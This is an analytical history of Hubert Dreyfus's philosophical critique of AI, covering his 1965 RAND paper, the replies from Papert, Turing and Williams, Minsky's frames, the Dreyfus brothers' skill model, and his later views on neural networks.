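# Hubert Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence

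## Symbolic AI and the 1965 RAND paper

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher known internationally for his criticism of artificial intelligence (AI). He encountered the work of the German philosopher Martin Heidegger as a student at Harvard, taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for most of the 1960s, and then spent almost half a century at the University of California, Berkeley. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam Hubert Dreyfus*, his reading of Heidegger centered on the idea that knowing how to do something comes before knowing that something is true. His writings on AI make three claims that readers often treat as one: that programs made of explicit symbols and rules cannot produce intelligence, that no digital computer can, and that intelligence needs a body and a culture like ours.

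Dreyfus first encountered AI in the form of symbolic AI, which dominated the field into the 1980s. It treats thinking as information processing, as Brey explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001). Internal symbols stand for things in the world, and formal rules transform the symbols without regard to their meaning. Phenomenology, the tradition Dreyfus worked in, starts from experience and describes how things appear to people before they have any theory of them.

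On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh that he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. In *Heuristic Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell (1958) predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem; a computer would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value; and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. Simon also warned the audience that there were still very few successful programs of this kind, according to extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020).

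### The evidence of stagnation

Dreyfus's students at MIT told him that computers were making his courses on knowledge and perception obsolete. His brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization in Santa Monica, and through him RAND hired Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate the work of Newell and Simon. Dreyfus gave a talk there in August 1964. RAND issued the written version in December 1965, over Newell and Simon's objections, as Brey recounts.

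Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) examines how far anyone could program a digital computer to do the simple things that children and some animals do: play games, solve easy problems, read sentences and recognize patterns. It sets aside questions philosophers liked to ask about robots, such as whether one could fall in love. Dreyfus thought that work on games, problem solving and translation had all had dramatic early success and then stalled unexpectedly. By his account, work on pattern recognition started late, had no easy early successes, and soon stalled too.

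Dreyfus's main example was chess. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a program that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board. Newell and Simon, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, then wrote a more elaborate one. A ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves in its last official game, in October 1960.

The early success in problem solving was the Logic Theorist, also by Newell, Shaw and Simon, which in 1957 proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic. It worked by heuristic search, trying out steps and using rules of thumb to limit how many it had to examine. Dreyfus compared it with a program by the logician Hao Wang that proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics. The comparison was damaging because Newell and Simon offered the heuristics as a model of human thinking.

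Machine translation had cost the most. Anthony Oettinger of Harvard had produced a mechanical dictionary by 1954, and over the next decade five government agencies spent about $16 million on the field. Oettinger now called the outlook "grim." In pattern recognition, programs could read hand-sent Morse code and some hand-printed letters, but programmers generally had to tell the machine which features to look for.

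This comparison of promises with results is hard to dispute, but it is much weaker as evidence of a limit, since a few slow years can have many causes. Dreyfus recognized this. He asked whether the field was meeting ordinary resistance or resembled a man who climbs a tree and reports progress toward the moon, an image he later developed into the charge of a "first-step fallacy". To answer this, he needed to explain what the programs were missing.

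### Three abilities the programs lacked

Dreyfus's account starts from Newell and Simon's published record of a chess player thinking aloud. "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook," the player says, and then works through a line of play: push a pawn, the bishop retreats, check with the queen, take the rook. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out," which is what programs do. Counting out does not explain how the player came to notice the rook.

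Dreyfus thought the player could not have noticed the rook by checking every enemy piece and its possible defenders, even very fast and unconsciously. Newell, Shaw and Simon had estimated that a human considers considerably fewer than 100 positions in analyzing a move, and most of that work came after the player noticed the rook. And if unconscious counting is quick and accurate, why does the player switch to slow, conscious counting at this point? If it is not, what does the player gain by repeating it consciously?

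Dreyfus's own answer is that cues from all over the board stay on what the psychologist William James called the "fringes of consciousness." The player does not attend to them, but they make one part of the board look promising or dangerous. In the same way, the front of a familiar house looks thicker than a mere facade because one is marginally aware of the rooms behind it.

This plausibly describes chess players, but its implications for machines are less clear. A program can quickly check every piece for defenders, so it can find the undefended rook without fringe consciousness. Dreyfus's point applies only when the things to check are too numerous to list.

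Dreyfus based his discussion of the ability to tell the essential from the inessential on a different experiment, Newell, Shaw and Simon's General Problem Solver. The program transformed one logical expression into another by repeatedly reducing the difference between them. To help it plan, the researchers sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight "essential" ones, which made large changes (turning "P or P" into "P"), and four "inessential" ones, which made small changes (turning "P or Q" into "Q or P"). The program first solved a simplified problem that ignored the inessential differences and then filled in the details. Dreyfus observed that the researchers had sorted the operations before the program began, and he considered this sorting the part that required insight.

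He also pointed to a moment in the thinking-aloud records when a subject saw that a rule would merely undo an earlier step and went back to correct that step. The program had nothing corresponding to this. Newell and Simon listed five such mismatches and attributed them to missing mechanisms, which they expected to add. Dreyfus took them as signs of some form of thinking other than search.

In discussing tolerance of ambiguity, Dreyfus relied on the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation and despaired of it. Bar-Hillel's example is a child's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing tool or a playpen, and the grammar fits both. Readers see at once that it means a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Bar-Hillel held that no imaginable program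 could do the same. He called the obvious remedy, giving the machine a universal encyclopedia, "utterly chimerical" because the facts people know are in a sense infinite in number.

Dreyfus added that even a complete list of facts would not help if the machine had to search it for every sentence. People reduce ambiguity only as far as the task requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs a distance in feet.

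### Arguments of principle and the table of four areas

Dreyfus blamed researchers' confidence that they would overcome these difficulties on what he called the associationist assumption, that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate steps. If it does, a program for any mental feat exists and someone only has to find it. He could find no independent evidence for the assumption. The programs were supposed to confirm it, but when they failed to match people, researchers used the assumption to explain the failures away.

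Dreyfus accepted the premises of a better argument for optimism. The brain is a physical object, so if equations describe every physical process and a digital computer can solve them, the computer could in principle simulate a brain. He denied that this showed people think in discrete steps. Ions in a solution settle into equilibrium without calculating anything, even though a computer can calculate the result step by step. He also thought simulating the brain this way was useless in practice, because nobody knew its equations and solving them would take prohibitively long.

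According to the paper's summary, AI must wait in two of its four areas for "computers of an entirely different sort." The body of the paper supports a weaker claim about digital computers. Dreyfus left open the possibility of a digital machine that simulates the brain, and objected only that nobody could build one. In a footnote, he added that even a simulated brain might not be enough if intelligence depends on the body, a view he drew from the French phenomenologist Maurice Merleau-Ponty, but he said he would not defend that view there.

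What remained was a case against programs that work on explicit data. It has three arguments, each tied to one of the human abilities.

Dreyfus illustrates the argument from endless facts with a bettor at a racetrack. Usually the bettor need only consider the horse's age, jockey and past performance. But sometimes another fact can decide the race, such as the horse's allergy to goldenrod or the jockey's recent quarrel with the owner. A machine that examined every such factor would never finish, while one that left some out would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Sampling the neglected factors at random would not help, because the machine would first need a list of them.

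A program that plans must distinguish essential from inessential operations. If the programmer does not supply this distinction, a higher-level program must, and that program needs the same distinction for its own task, which leads to a regress. Dreyfus thought people avoid this regress because their needs guide them before the needs are definite. On his account, a person feels that a situation is unsatisfactory and learns what was wrong only by finding what relieves the feeling.

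Dreyfus's last argument is that meaning depends on context. A word gets its meaning partly from the words around it, and they get theirs partly from it. A computer that can use only fully determinate meanings would therefore have to settle what every word means before it could settle what any one of them means. Dreyfus found the same circularity in chess. Whether a piece is in danger depends on who has the initiative and whether a forced mate is available, and at some point a program must define those in terms of danger.

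With these arguments in hand he divided intelligent activity into four areas and made a forecast for each.

| Area | What marks it | Examples | Forecast for digital computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Meaning and context do not matter; people learn by repetition | Nonsense syllables, word-by-word translation, trial-and-error mazes | Programmable |
| Non-formal | Meaning and context matter and stay implicit; people learn from examples | Riddles, translating natural language, ill-structured problems, distorted patterns | Out of reach |
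| Simple formal | Meanings are explicit; exact rules, and few enough possibilities to calculate | Nim, checkers, proofs in decidable mathematics, reading typed pages | Further progress |
| Complex formal | Exact rules, but too many possibilities to calculate in practice | Chess, go, proofs in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Limited success |

Based on the table, Dreyfus advised that people do the "zeroing in" and machines do the "counting out." A chess player with such a helper, he wrote, "would be a formidable opponent." He compared researchers who insisted on more to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and concluded that they would soon produce gold.

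### Papert's reply

Simon was furious, above all because RAND had lent the paper respectability, and he resented "the RAND name attached to that garbage." Dreyfus remembered that colleagues in AI at MIT did not dare be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of the conversational program ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus's position but made a point of eating with him in public because he thought the others were behaving childishly.

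The fullest answer came from Seymour Papert, a mathematician in the MIT group. In a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) tried to show that Dreyfus was incompetent as well as wrong. Much of the memo is abuse, but some of its corrections are valid. Dreyfus had accused Simon of hiding the failures of his chess program behind a boastful 1962 article. Papert pointed out that the article was about rules that human subjects followed to find winning combinations. Four months after it appeared, Newell, Shaw and Simon called the existing chess programs "mediocre" in print, and Dreyfus himself quoted the remark.

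Dreyfus had also written that a checkers program can explore all possibilities up to twenty moves deep. Papert took seven as a plausible average number of legal moves in a checkers position. With seven choices at each move, there are 7²⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁶, sequences of twenty moves, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need about 2,500 years to examine them all. So checkers is no more "calculable" in full than chess, and the distinction between the simple formal and complex formal areas becomes a matter of degree.

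Papert's best reply to Dreyfus's arguments of principle is a pair of equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Neither unknown can be fixed without the other, yet both can be found with school algebra. Programmers also routinely define things in terms of themselves. The factorial of n, for example, is n times the factorial of n − 1, and the definition isn't circular because the factorial of 0 is set at 1. Mutual dependence is therefore no obstacle in itself, which defeats the argument from context as Dreyfus stated it. But unlike a conversation, the equations come with their unknowns already listed. Papert's reply therefore leaves open the problem Dreyfus raised in the racetrack argument, which is how to decide which facts belong in the calculation.

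Papert accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human" fallacy, that is, of comparing the machine with a person who never overlooks anything. A machine that ignores some factors will sometimes lose to an intelligent person, but so will other people, because everyone ignores some factors. The objection is fair and refutes Dreyfus's conclusion, but it does not explain how ordinary people, who overlook nearly everything, so often overlook only what is unimportant.

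Papert also thought it perverse to infer the limits of all digital computers from a handful of early programs. The programs were small, ran on weak machines, and had played so few games that they were almost certainly full of errors. He believed that intelligence comes from a large body of knowledge, so small experiments were bound to look stupid. This seems right, and it is the memo's most damaging point, because Dreyfus based his belief that the boundary was close on those programs. Papert was more careful about what machines could already do. He conceded that ambiguity was a serious practical problem in programming computers to handle speech, vision and text. He also admitted that he could not show a machine recognizing family resemblances, one of Dreyfus's main examples of a human ability.

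### The match with Mac Hack

By then Dreyfus had lost a game of chess to a computer program called Mac Hack. Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT and a capable player, started writing it in mid-November 1966, according to CASTAC's *MacHack VI*, a history on an anthropology blog. Papert took credit for arranging the game. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Richard Greenblatt* (2005), Greenblatt remembered that Gerald Sussman, another member of the group, brought Dreyfus over. An online database of chess games shows that Dreyfus played white and lost in 37 moves. A computing newsletter reprinted the game under a line from the RAND paper, "no chess program can play even amateur chess."

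Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact about existing programs and had predicted nothing. He was right about the wording. The full sentence begins with "Still" and goes on to say that the championship Simon had promised was only two years away. Later retellings have exaggerated his claim; in CASTAC's version, Dreyfus believed that a computer could not beat even a child. In *What Computers Can't Do* he repeated that no program available in 1965 could beat an amateur, and he called himself a "rank amateur," as quoted in *The chess game "Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ" (1967) annotated* (2017).

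Dreyfus's statement about the programs of 1965 was probably a little too strong, but close to the truth. A program begun eleven months after the paper came out cannot refute it. A possible counterexample is the chess program that a group of MIT students finished in 1962, which Dreyfus did not discuss. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, that program "could beat amateurs." But Greenblatt saw printouts of its analysis and was "horrified by the play."

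Dreyfus allowed that his objection was "only a practical" one for chess, since it is a finite game with exact rules and a machine could in principle count out every line. But he wrote that programs relying on heuristics faced a limit in principle. Such a program, he argued, either judges positions by fixed, isolated measures and plays crudely, or tries to take everything into account and runs into the circle about danger.

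Mac Hack was a heuristic program that kept running tallies of which pieces attacked which squares, picked out a few plausible moves at each step, and followed exchanges of pieces to the end before evaluating a position. In Dreyfus's terms its heuristics were crude, but they were enough to beat him. The tournaments that followed are better evidence of the program's strength than one game against a weak player. It lost four games and drew one in its first tournament, in January 1967, for a rating of around 1200, the level of a decent social player. Greenblatt recalled that its best tournament performance was later about 1820, and that it once drew with a player rated 1880, roughly two classes below a national master.

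Strictly speaking, the match did not refute Dreyfus's account of AI in 1965 or his argument in principle, because he had never said how well a crude program might play. It did count against his forecast that the boundary was near. Papert argued that if Mac Hack was not a significant development, then "near" meant somewhere beyond the chess that most people can play. If it was significant, Dreyfus had put the boundary in the wrong place, and he had used the same method to place it for language and perception.

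## What Computers Can't Do: rules, the body and skill, 1967 to 1986

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, asked why AI researchers stayed so confident after a decade of disappointing results. In the RAND paper he had blamed a single "associationist assumption", that all thinking breaks down into simple, determinate steps. By 1972 he had two kinds of researcher to answer. Newell and Simon wanted programs that go through the same steps as people. Marvin Minsky, a leader of AI research at MIT, wanted programs that worked, whether or not people think that way. Someone in Minsky's position could give up the claim about human thinking and lose nothing, so Dreyfus now distinguished four assumptions:

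- The biological assumption is that at some level, usually that of the neurons, the brain processes information in discrete operations, with some equivalent of on/off switches.
- The psychological assumption is that the mind works as a device that applies formal rules to bits of information.
- The epistemological assumption is that all knowledge can be formalized, so that logical relations can express whatever people understand.
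- The ontological assumption is that the world consists of facts, each logically independent of all the others. Everything that matters to intelligent behavior would then break down into elements that stay the same in every situation.

### The case against the four assumptions

The biological assumption had some appeal because neurons fire in all-or-nothing bursts, which look like binary digits. Dreyfus replied that the shape of the signal doesn't show whether the brain is digital. The brain would be digital if each pulse stood for a step in the processing, but analog, like a slide rule, if the rate of firing carried the information. He thought the evidence favored the analog view. He added that even a digital brain might be a network of randomly connected neurons, which would not be running anything like Newell and Simon's programs. By the early 1970s, few AI researchers still held the biological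 assumption, and nobody defended it.

Newell and Simon held the psychological assumption, and Brey thinks most symbolic AI shared it. They claimed a "general framework" for human problem solving based on programs that matched single subjects, with the five exceptions they had listed. Dreyfus compared this to Galileo announcing a law of falling bodies that held for all but five objects. He also found their reasoning circular, because they adopted the idea that people follow programs as the simplest working hypothesis and then counted the programs they wrote as evidence for it.

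That complaint is fair, but Dreyfus went further. He argued that there is no coherent level of description between the physics of the brain and a person's experience, and therefore no level at which "mental processing" could occur. This seems too strong. He recognized that people describe a computer by how its switches are organized and ignore the electrons, and he did not show that a similar description of the brain is impossible.

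The epistemological assumption is weaker, and according to Brey all symbolic AI rests on it. Dreyfus explained it with the example of riding a bicycle. A rider who stays upright winds along a series of curves, and the curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Nobody supposes that the rider calculates this, but the formula describes what the rider does, and AI researchers hope that such formulas will also be enough to make a machine do the same.

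Dreyfus tested that hope on language. The linguist Noam Chomsky had found formal rules for telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but those rules do not cover how people use a sentence on a given occasion. In a conversation about promising authors, "The idea is in the pen" makes sense, although it breaks any sensible rule about what pens can contain. A programmer could add a rule for such cases, but speakers could break that one too and still be understood.

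The example draws on an argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. To apply a rule, a person must recognize that the situation falls under it. If that recognition takes another rule, then applying the second rule may take a third, and so on without end. People stop because, given what they are doing, the meaning of the rule is obvious. A computer stops at inputs that need no interpretation, such as the holes in a punched card. The regress alone therefore does not show that machine intelligence is impossible. Whether it is possible depends on the ontological assumption, which holds that such inputs are enough to rebuild a human situation.

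Minsky had guessed that common sense takes about a hundred thousand "elements of knowledge" and very great intelligence a million, and he invited doubters to multiply by ten. John McCarthy, who directed AI research at Stanford, treated a situation as the complete state of affairs at an instant. Dreyfus answered with McCarthy's own example of being at home. A person can be at home while standing in the backyard, yet not be at home inside a house they own but haven't moved into. The parts of an object also depend on what people want to do with it. According to the University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), Wittgenstein's point was that one would divide a chair into parts differently to buy it, paint it or ship it.

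If a fact's relevance depends on the situation, a program must first identify the situation. In a discussion of intellectual history, "He follows Marx" refers to Karl, not Groucho. But a program can recognize the subject only from further facts, and it needs a broader context to tell which of those are relevant. Either the contexts go on forever or there is an ultimate one that doesn't have to be recognized. Dreyfus thought that people have an ultimate context, human life, and that nobody can list its features from outside.

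Dreyfus considered a possible solution. Babies respond in fixed ways to a few things, such as nipples and smiles, so a programmer might build in similar reflexes and let the machine learn the rest. He did not rule this out, but he observed that nobody in AI was trying it and that it left unexplained how fixed responses become flexible.

### The background and the body

Dreyfus's own account starts from the claim that people are already busy with something, and that this makes some things stand out to them. They do not first meet bare facts and then interpret them. Heidegger's best-known example is a hammer. A carpenter at work picks it up and hammers, without first perceiving an object of a certain weight and inferring that it would drive nails. The carpenter thinks about its weight only if it turns out to be too heavy. Heidegger called the way equipment shows up in use "readiness-to-hand".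 Another of his examples, which Dreyfus quoted in 1972, is the direction signal on a car. It is a signal only because there are traffic rules and other drivers who give way. Dreyfus called the unstated familiarity with such practices "the background".

The philosopher Charles Taylor used the racetrack example to show how background understanding helps people recognize which facts are relevant. A bettor reads that a jockey's mother died yesterday and bets against the form. Nobody listing facts about horse racing would have included the effects of grief. A machine could collect every fact about the jockey, but it would then have to check them all for an effect on the race, including the fact that his second cousin had become dogcatcher in another city. The bettor already thinks of a race as a struggle that can go wrong in many ways, so the death stands out.

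Merleau-Ponty added an account of the body, which in his view organizes what people perceive before they make any judgment about it. To feel silk, people must learn to move the hand in a certain way and to expect certain sensations. Until then they feel only a confusion. They can recognize a rough surface by hand, by foot or by eye without comparing lists of features. Dreyfus illustrated this with someone who reaches for water and gets milk. The first sip tastes of neither. Once the drinker thinks of milk, the other qualities become recognizable, including whether it is sour. The drinker uses no checklist and is only trying to cope with what is in the glass. Dreyfus came to call this direct way of responding "skillful coping".

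He also sketched how someone could acquire a skill without calculating. A person waves a hand at random, happens to touch something, finds that this satisfies a need, and repeats the movement. The only principle is "Do that again." This is a plausible way to learn to reach for things, but a machine could presumably store and repeat a successful movement too, so the sketch does not yet show a difference between people and machines.

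### Which premise carries the argument

The argument that embodied skill resists formalization is spread over several chapters of the book. In order, it runs:

1. Everyday intelligence depends on recognizing complex patterns and on seeing what matters in a situation.
2. People do both by bodily skill. They have a partly indefinite expectation of the whole, which gives the details their meaning and changes as they act.
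3. A symbolic program can use only definite data, which it combines by explicit rules.
4. No combination of definite data and explicit rules can do the work of such an expectation.
5. So no symbolic program can have these skills.
6. So no symbolic program can have everyday intelligence.

The argument depends on its fourth step, because an AI researcher could accept the first three and still expect a program to get the same results by other means.

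The philosopher Bernard Williams pressed this point when he reviewed the book for The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He thought that phrases like "zeroing in" had two meanings. They can mean the ability to find what matters in a problem, which is essential, but saying that machines lack it only repeats that they cannot solve the problem. They can also mean an experience in which the problem seems to rearrange itself. Machines may never have that experience, but Dreyfus had given little reason to think they need it. This is a good objection, because the second step may describe human experience perfectly and still not support the fourth.

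Williams also complained that Dreyfus treated intelligence as all or nothing. He argued that even if a human world is too tightly connected to program in pieces, a machine that matched some simpler animal would be a triumph, and that only detailed research could show which abilities can be separated from the rest.

Williams's most damaging point concerned Dreyfus's concession that someone could in principle build an artificial agent with a body, out of parts sufficiently like human ones. Williams argued that people who could build such an agent would understand how its structure produces its behavior, and that it is unclear why they could not then model that structure on a digital computer. Dreyfus had accepted since 1965 that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain. The fourth step can therefore hold only for programs whose symbols stand for the facts of everyday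 life. If it holds, it counts against symbolic AI but leaves open whether some other program on a digital computer could be intelligent. The argument also does not show that intelligence needs a body, since the second step is only about how people manage.

### Turing's reply

The mathematician Alan Turing had answered a similar argument in 1950, in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". According to that argument, people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every conceivable circumstance. Turing distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, from laws of behavior, which describe what people do whether or not they know it. He was willing to accept that there is no complete set of rules of conduct. But he argued that the only way to find laws of behavior is to look for them, and that no one could ever say we had searched long enough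 to rule them out.

Turing used a small program on the Manchester computer to show that behavior can be governed entirely by rules that an observer may search for in vain. Given one sixteen-digit number, the program returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the output for a number they had not tried.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig call the objection the "argument from informality" in their standard AI textbook and name Dreyfus as a leading proponent. Their answer differs from Turing's. They think the critique counts against programming with logical rules, not against computers in general.

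Turing's reply counters any argument based only on AI's failures. Setargew Kenaw (2008), for example, argued in *Hubert L. Dreyfus's Critique of Classical AI and its Rationalist Assumptions* that symbolic AI's failure to build a thinking machine had refuted rationalism, the view that the mind works by logical rules. Dreyfus himself called the field's record a "crucial experiment". If Turing is right, that record rules out only the particular sets of rules that people had tried.

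Dreyfus answered that the phrase "laws of behavior" is ambiguous. If it means physical laws, human bodies do obey them, but so do planes and boats, so this doesn't show that people think by following a program. Symbolic AI needs laws that connect one meaningful fact with another, such as what someone said with what they meant by it. The success of physics is no evidence that such laws exist, and Dreyfus asked why the burden of proof should fall on the people who doubt it.

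Dreyfus still thought that simulating the physics instead was hopeless in practice, and now cited H. J. Bremermann's estimate that no system can process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second for each gram of its mass. At that rate, a computer as heavy as the Earth would process fewer than 4 × 10⁹¹ bits in a billion years. The argument is weak because Dreyfus gave no reason to think that simulating a brain would require processing anywhere near that many bits.

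Dreyfus's point about the ambiguity is better. It shows that Turing had given no positive reason to expect the laws that symbolic AI needs, but Dreyfus has to rely on the regress of contexts to show that no such laws exist.

### Minsky's frames and the birthday party

In 1974 Minsky offered a way to stop that regress. He proposed that knowledge comes in "frames", data structures that each describe a typical situation. A frame for a child's birthday party has slots for the guests, the presents, the games and the cake, filled with default values until the program receives different information. A program with the right frame doesn't have to search all its stored knowledge, because the frame lists what usually matters at a party.

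A story by the AI researcher Eugene Charniak shows why this was attractive. Dreyfus discussed it in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98* (1998). Penny and Janet are shopping for presents for Jack's birthday, and Janet decides on a kite. Penny tells her not to buy it because Jack has a kite. "He will make you take it back," she says. The kite mentioned just before "it" is the one Jack already owns, but any four-year-old knows that "it" means the new one. A program could work this out if its birthday frame included the fact that people return presents they already have.

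The frame helps, however, only if the program has already recognized that it is dealing with a birthday, and cake, children and wrapped boxes also turn up in bakeries and toy shops. A further frame could specify when to use the birthday frame, but the program would then need a way to select that frame from all the others in memory, which is the same problem again. Dreyfus discussed frames in the 1979 edition of his book. He thought they only replaced the problem of finding the relevant facts with the problem of finding the relevant description of a situation.

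Minsky had a partial answer. A program can start with the frame that a few cues suggest, check how well it fits, and switch to a related one if it fits badly. If the cues trigger the first guess directly, the program needs no further frame to choose it. Dreyfus denied that any object or word has the same significance in every situation, but the cues can be fallible as long as the program can correct itself. People make the same kind of mistake, as Dreyfus's milk drinker does with the first sip. The regress therefore does not show that frames must fail, though it leaves open whether a program with a great many frames can, in practice, guess well enough and recover quickly enough from bad guesses.

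There is a little evidence that explicit rules of relevance were hard to write. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project, which began in 1984, set out to write down common sense by hand. According to University of Houston notes for a class on Dreyfus's critique, Lenat tried to state such rules and failed after more than 1,000 of them. The notes give no details, so we cannot tell from them whether the task was impossible in principle.

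### From novice to expert

In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus remarked that people learning to drive or dance first follow rules, slowly and awkwardly, until at some point the body takes over. He and his brother Stuart developed this remark into a five-stage model in *Mind over Machine* (1986), using a driver as their main example.

A novice driver follows rules that mention only things anyone can identify without experience, such as shifting into second gear when the speedometer reaches ten miles an hour. An advanced beginner has driven enough to use cues that are hard to put into words, and shifts when the engine sounds as if it is straining. A competent driver recognizes too many cues to attend to them all, so he picks a goal and uses it to select what to notice. If he is in a hurry, he chooses a route for speed, ignores the scenery, and feels responsible for how the choice turns out.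 A proficient driver who comes to a bend in the rain feels at once that the car is going too fast, and then has to decide whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An expert's foot comes off the accelerator without any such decision.

Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart used their model of skill acquisition to argue against expert systems, the commercial success of AI in the early 1980s. To build an expert system, a programmer interviews a specialist, such as a doctor or a geologist, writes down the rules the specialist gives, and has a computer apply them. If the model is right, the specialist no longer uses rules. When asked for rules, the specialist gives the ones beginners learn, so the resulting program should reach competence at best.

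This argument is convincing as an explanation of why the interviews are so frustrating, but less convincing as a limit on what the programs can do. It assumes that a machine must work as the expert does to do as well, but a rule that no expert uses might still give the right answer. The distinction between the psychological and epistemological assumptions was supposed to separate the question of how experts work from the question of what a machine can do.

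The brothers also reported a test of the claim that experts don't need to deliberate. Julio Kaplan, an international master at chess, played a series of games at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master. Throughout, he listened to numbers at about one a second and added them up as fast as he could. The sums were meant to occupy the part of his mind that analyzes positions, but he still more than held his own.

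This demonstration is suggestive, but it tested only one player. His opponent was weaker, so a matching series without the sums would be needed to show how much the adding affected Kaplan's play. Adding spoken numbers may also leave a player largely free to picture the board. Simon's theory could also explain the result. He had proposed that masters store tens of thousands of familiar patterns of pieces, many of them linked to a plausible move. A player who recognized such patterns unconsciously could also play well at five seconds a move while adding. Kaplan's games are evidence that a master can play strongly with little conscious analysis, but they do not show whether the master is unconsciously following rules.

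## Neural networks and Heideggerian AI, 1986 to 2012

Defenders of symbolic AI usually replied to the Dreyfus brothers' account of expertise that the brain must be following rules, however it feels to be an expert, because nobody knew another way to produce intelligent behavior. The brothers had suggested in *Mind over Machine* that the brain stores something like holograms of past situations and matches new situations against them. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the third edition of his book, Dreyfus (1992) admitted that this was unconvincing, since nobody had found anything like a hologram in the brain. By then he had a better answer in connectionism, which trains networks of simple connected units on examples. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues had revived it in 1986, the year *Mind over Machine* came out.

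### Why networks escape the objection

In a typical network, some units receive the input, others produce the output, and "hidden" units connect the two. During training, the designer gives the network an input and compares its output with the correct one. A procedure called backpropagation then adjusts the strengths of the connections to reduce the error. After many examples, the network can often give a suitable output for an input it has never received.

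Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988) that such networks escape the objection to symbolic AI because nobody has to formalize anything. A symbolic programmer must find the elements and rules of a domain before the machine can do anything, whereas a network's designer supplies only situations and the right responses to them. The brothers suspected that no theory underlies common sense. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for years may learn how typical cases behave and what to do about them without learning any principles of physics.

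These networks ran on ordinary digital computers, so the brothers were not claiming that digital machines as such cannot be intelligent. They thought many researchers had confused two kinds of symbol. Unlike the symbols in Newell and Simon's programs, the zeros and ones in a computer that simulates a network do not stand for facts about the world.

A defender of symbolic AI could still say that a trained network has found a theory of its domain and stored it in the hidden units. In 1988 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus answered that what those units detect changes whenever the network makes a mistake and has to learn another example, so it can't be a lasting feature of the domain. Hubert withdrew this argument in 1992 because it begged the question, since a network that had found the right theory would make no more mistakes. He turned instead to NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text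 aloud. Researchers compared versions that had started from different random connection strengths and found no consistent set of features in the hidden units. This is some evidence that a system can perform a task without a theory of it, but it comes from one small network, and the researchers may have missed features they were not looking for.

### The defeat of the perceptron

By 1956 Frank Rosenblatt had trained a "perceptron", an early kind of neural network, to sort certain patterns into classes, and within a few years he was making claims as large as Simon's. By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still worked on networks. The immediate cause was *Perceptrons* (1969), a book by Minsky and Papert, who ran the rival laboratory at MIT and had circulated drafts since about 1965. They proved, correctly, that a perceptron without hidden units needs an impractically large number of detectors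 to tell whether an image has an odd or even number of lit points, or whether those points are all connected. They also guessed that adding more layers would be "sterile", and most of the field treated this guess as if it had been proved too.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus asked why so limited a proof had been enough. Part of their answer was hostility to holism, the idea that a network can respond to whole patterns without first breaking them into meaningful parts. Minsky and Papert openly said they wanted to dispel holism. The brothers traced this hostility to a philosophical tradition, running from Plato through Descartes, in which understanding a domain means having a theory of it. Researchers also considered thinking separate from pattern recognition and more important. A program that proved theorems therefore looked more impressive than a perceptron, which needed a great deal of calculation just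 to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones.

The point about which tasks looked impressive is persuasive. The broader philosophical explanation is harder to accept, because the brothers also mention a practical one. With the computers of the time, network researchers could only speculate about the brain, while symbolic programs seemed close to being useful. That would have drawn money and students to symbolic AI regardless of people's philosophical views.

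### Sharing our sense of what is similar

The brothers' remaining doubt was about generalization. A useful network must treat new inputs of the same type alike, but the training examples don't settle what counts as the same type. When a network gives an unexpected answer that its designer calls a failure, it may have learned a different classification that fits every example equally well.

In 1992 Dreyfus illustrated the problem with an unsourced story about an army network trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well on pictures the researchers had kept out of the training but failed on a new set. The researchers had taken the original pictures with tanks on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy day, so the network had learned to detect shadows.

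Designers can restrict the generalizations a network can learn, but Dreyfus and Dreyfus objected that the intelligence is then the designer's. This may not matter in a toy problem, but people generalize differently in different contexts. The brothers suggested that, to generalize as people do, a network may need the same size, architecture and initial connections as the human brain. To learn from its own experience, it would also need our needs, desires and emotions, and a body that can move and get hurt as ours can. They thought connectionism deserved a chance but might fail.

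The tank story does not support such a strong conclusion. It shows that examples alone may not determine what a network learns, but the army could have corrected the mistake with pictures of tanks on cloudy days. Evolution presumably limits what human brains can learn too, but nobody concludes from this that human intelligence really belongs to evolution.

Dreyfus made a better point in 1992, that somebody has to notice the mistake and know which pictures to add. He thought that in supervised learning, the person who supplies the correct answers also supplies the intelligence. When the world changes abruptly, as it did in the 1973 oil crisis, even the trainer may no longer know the correct answers.

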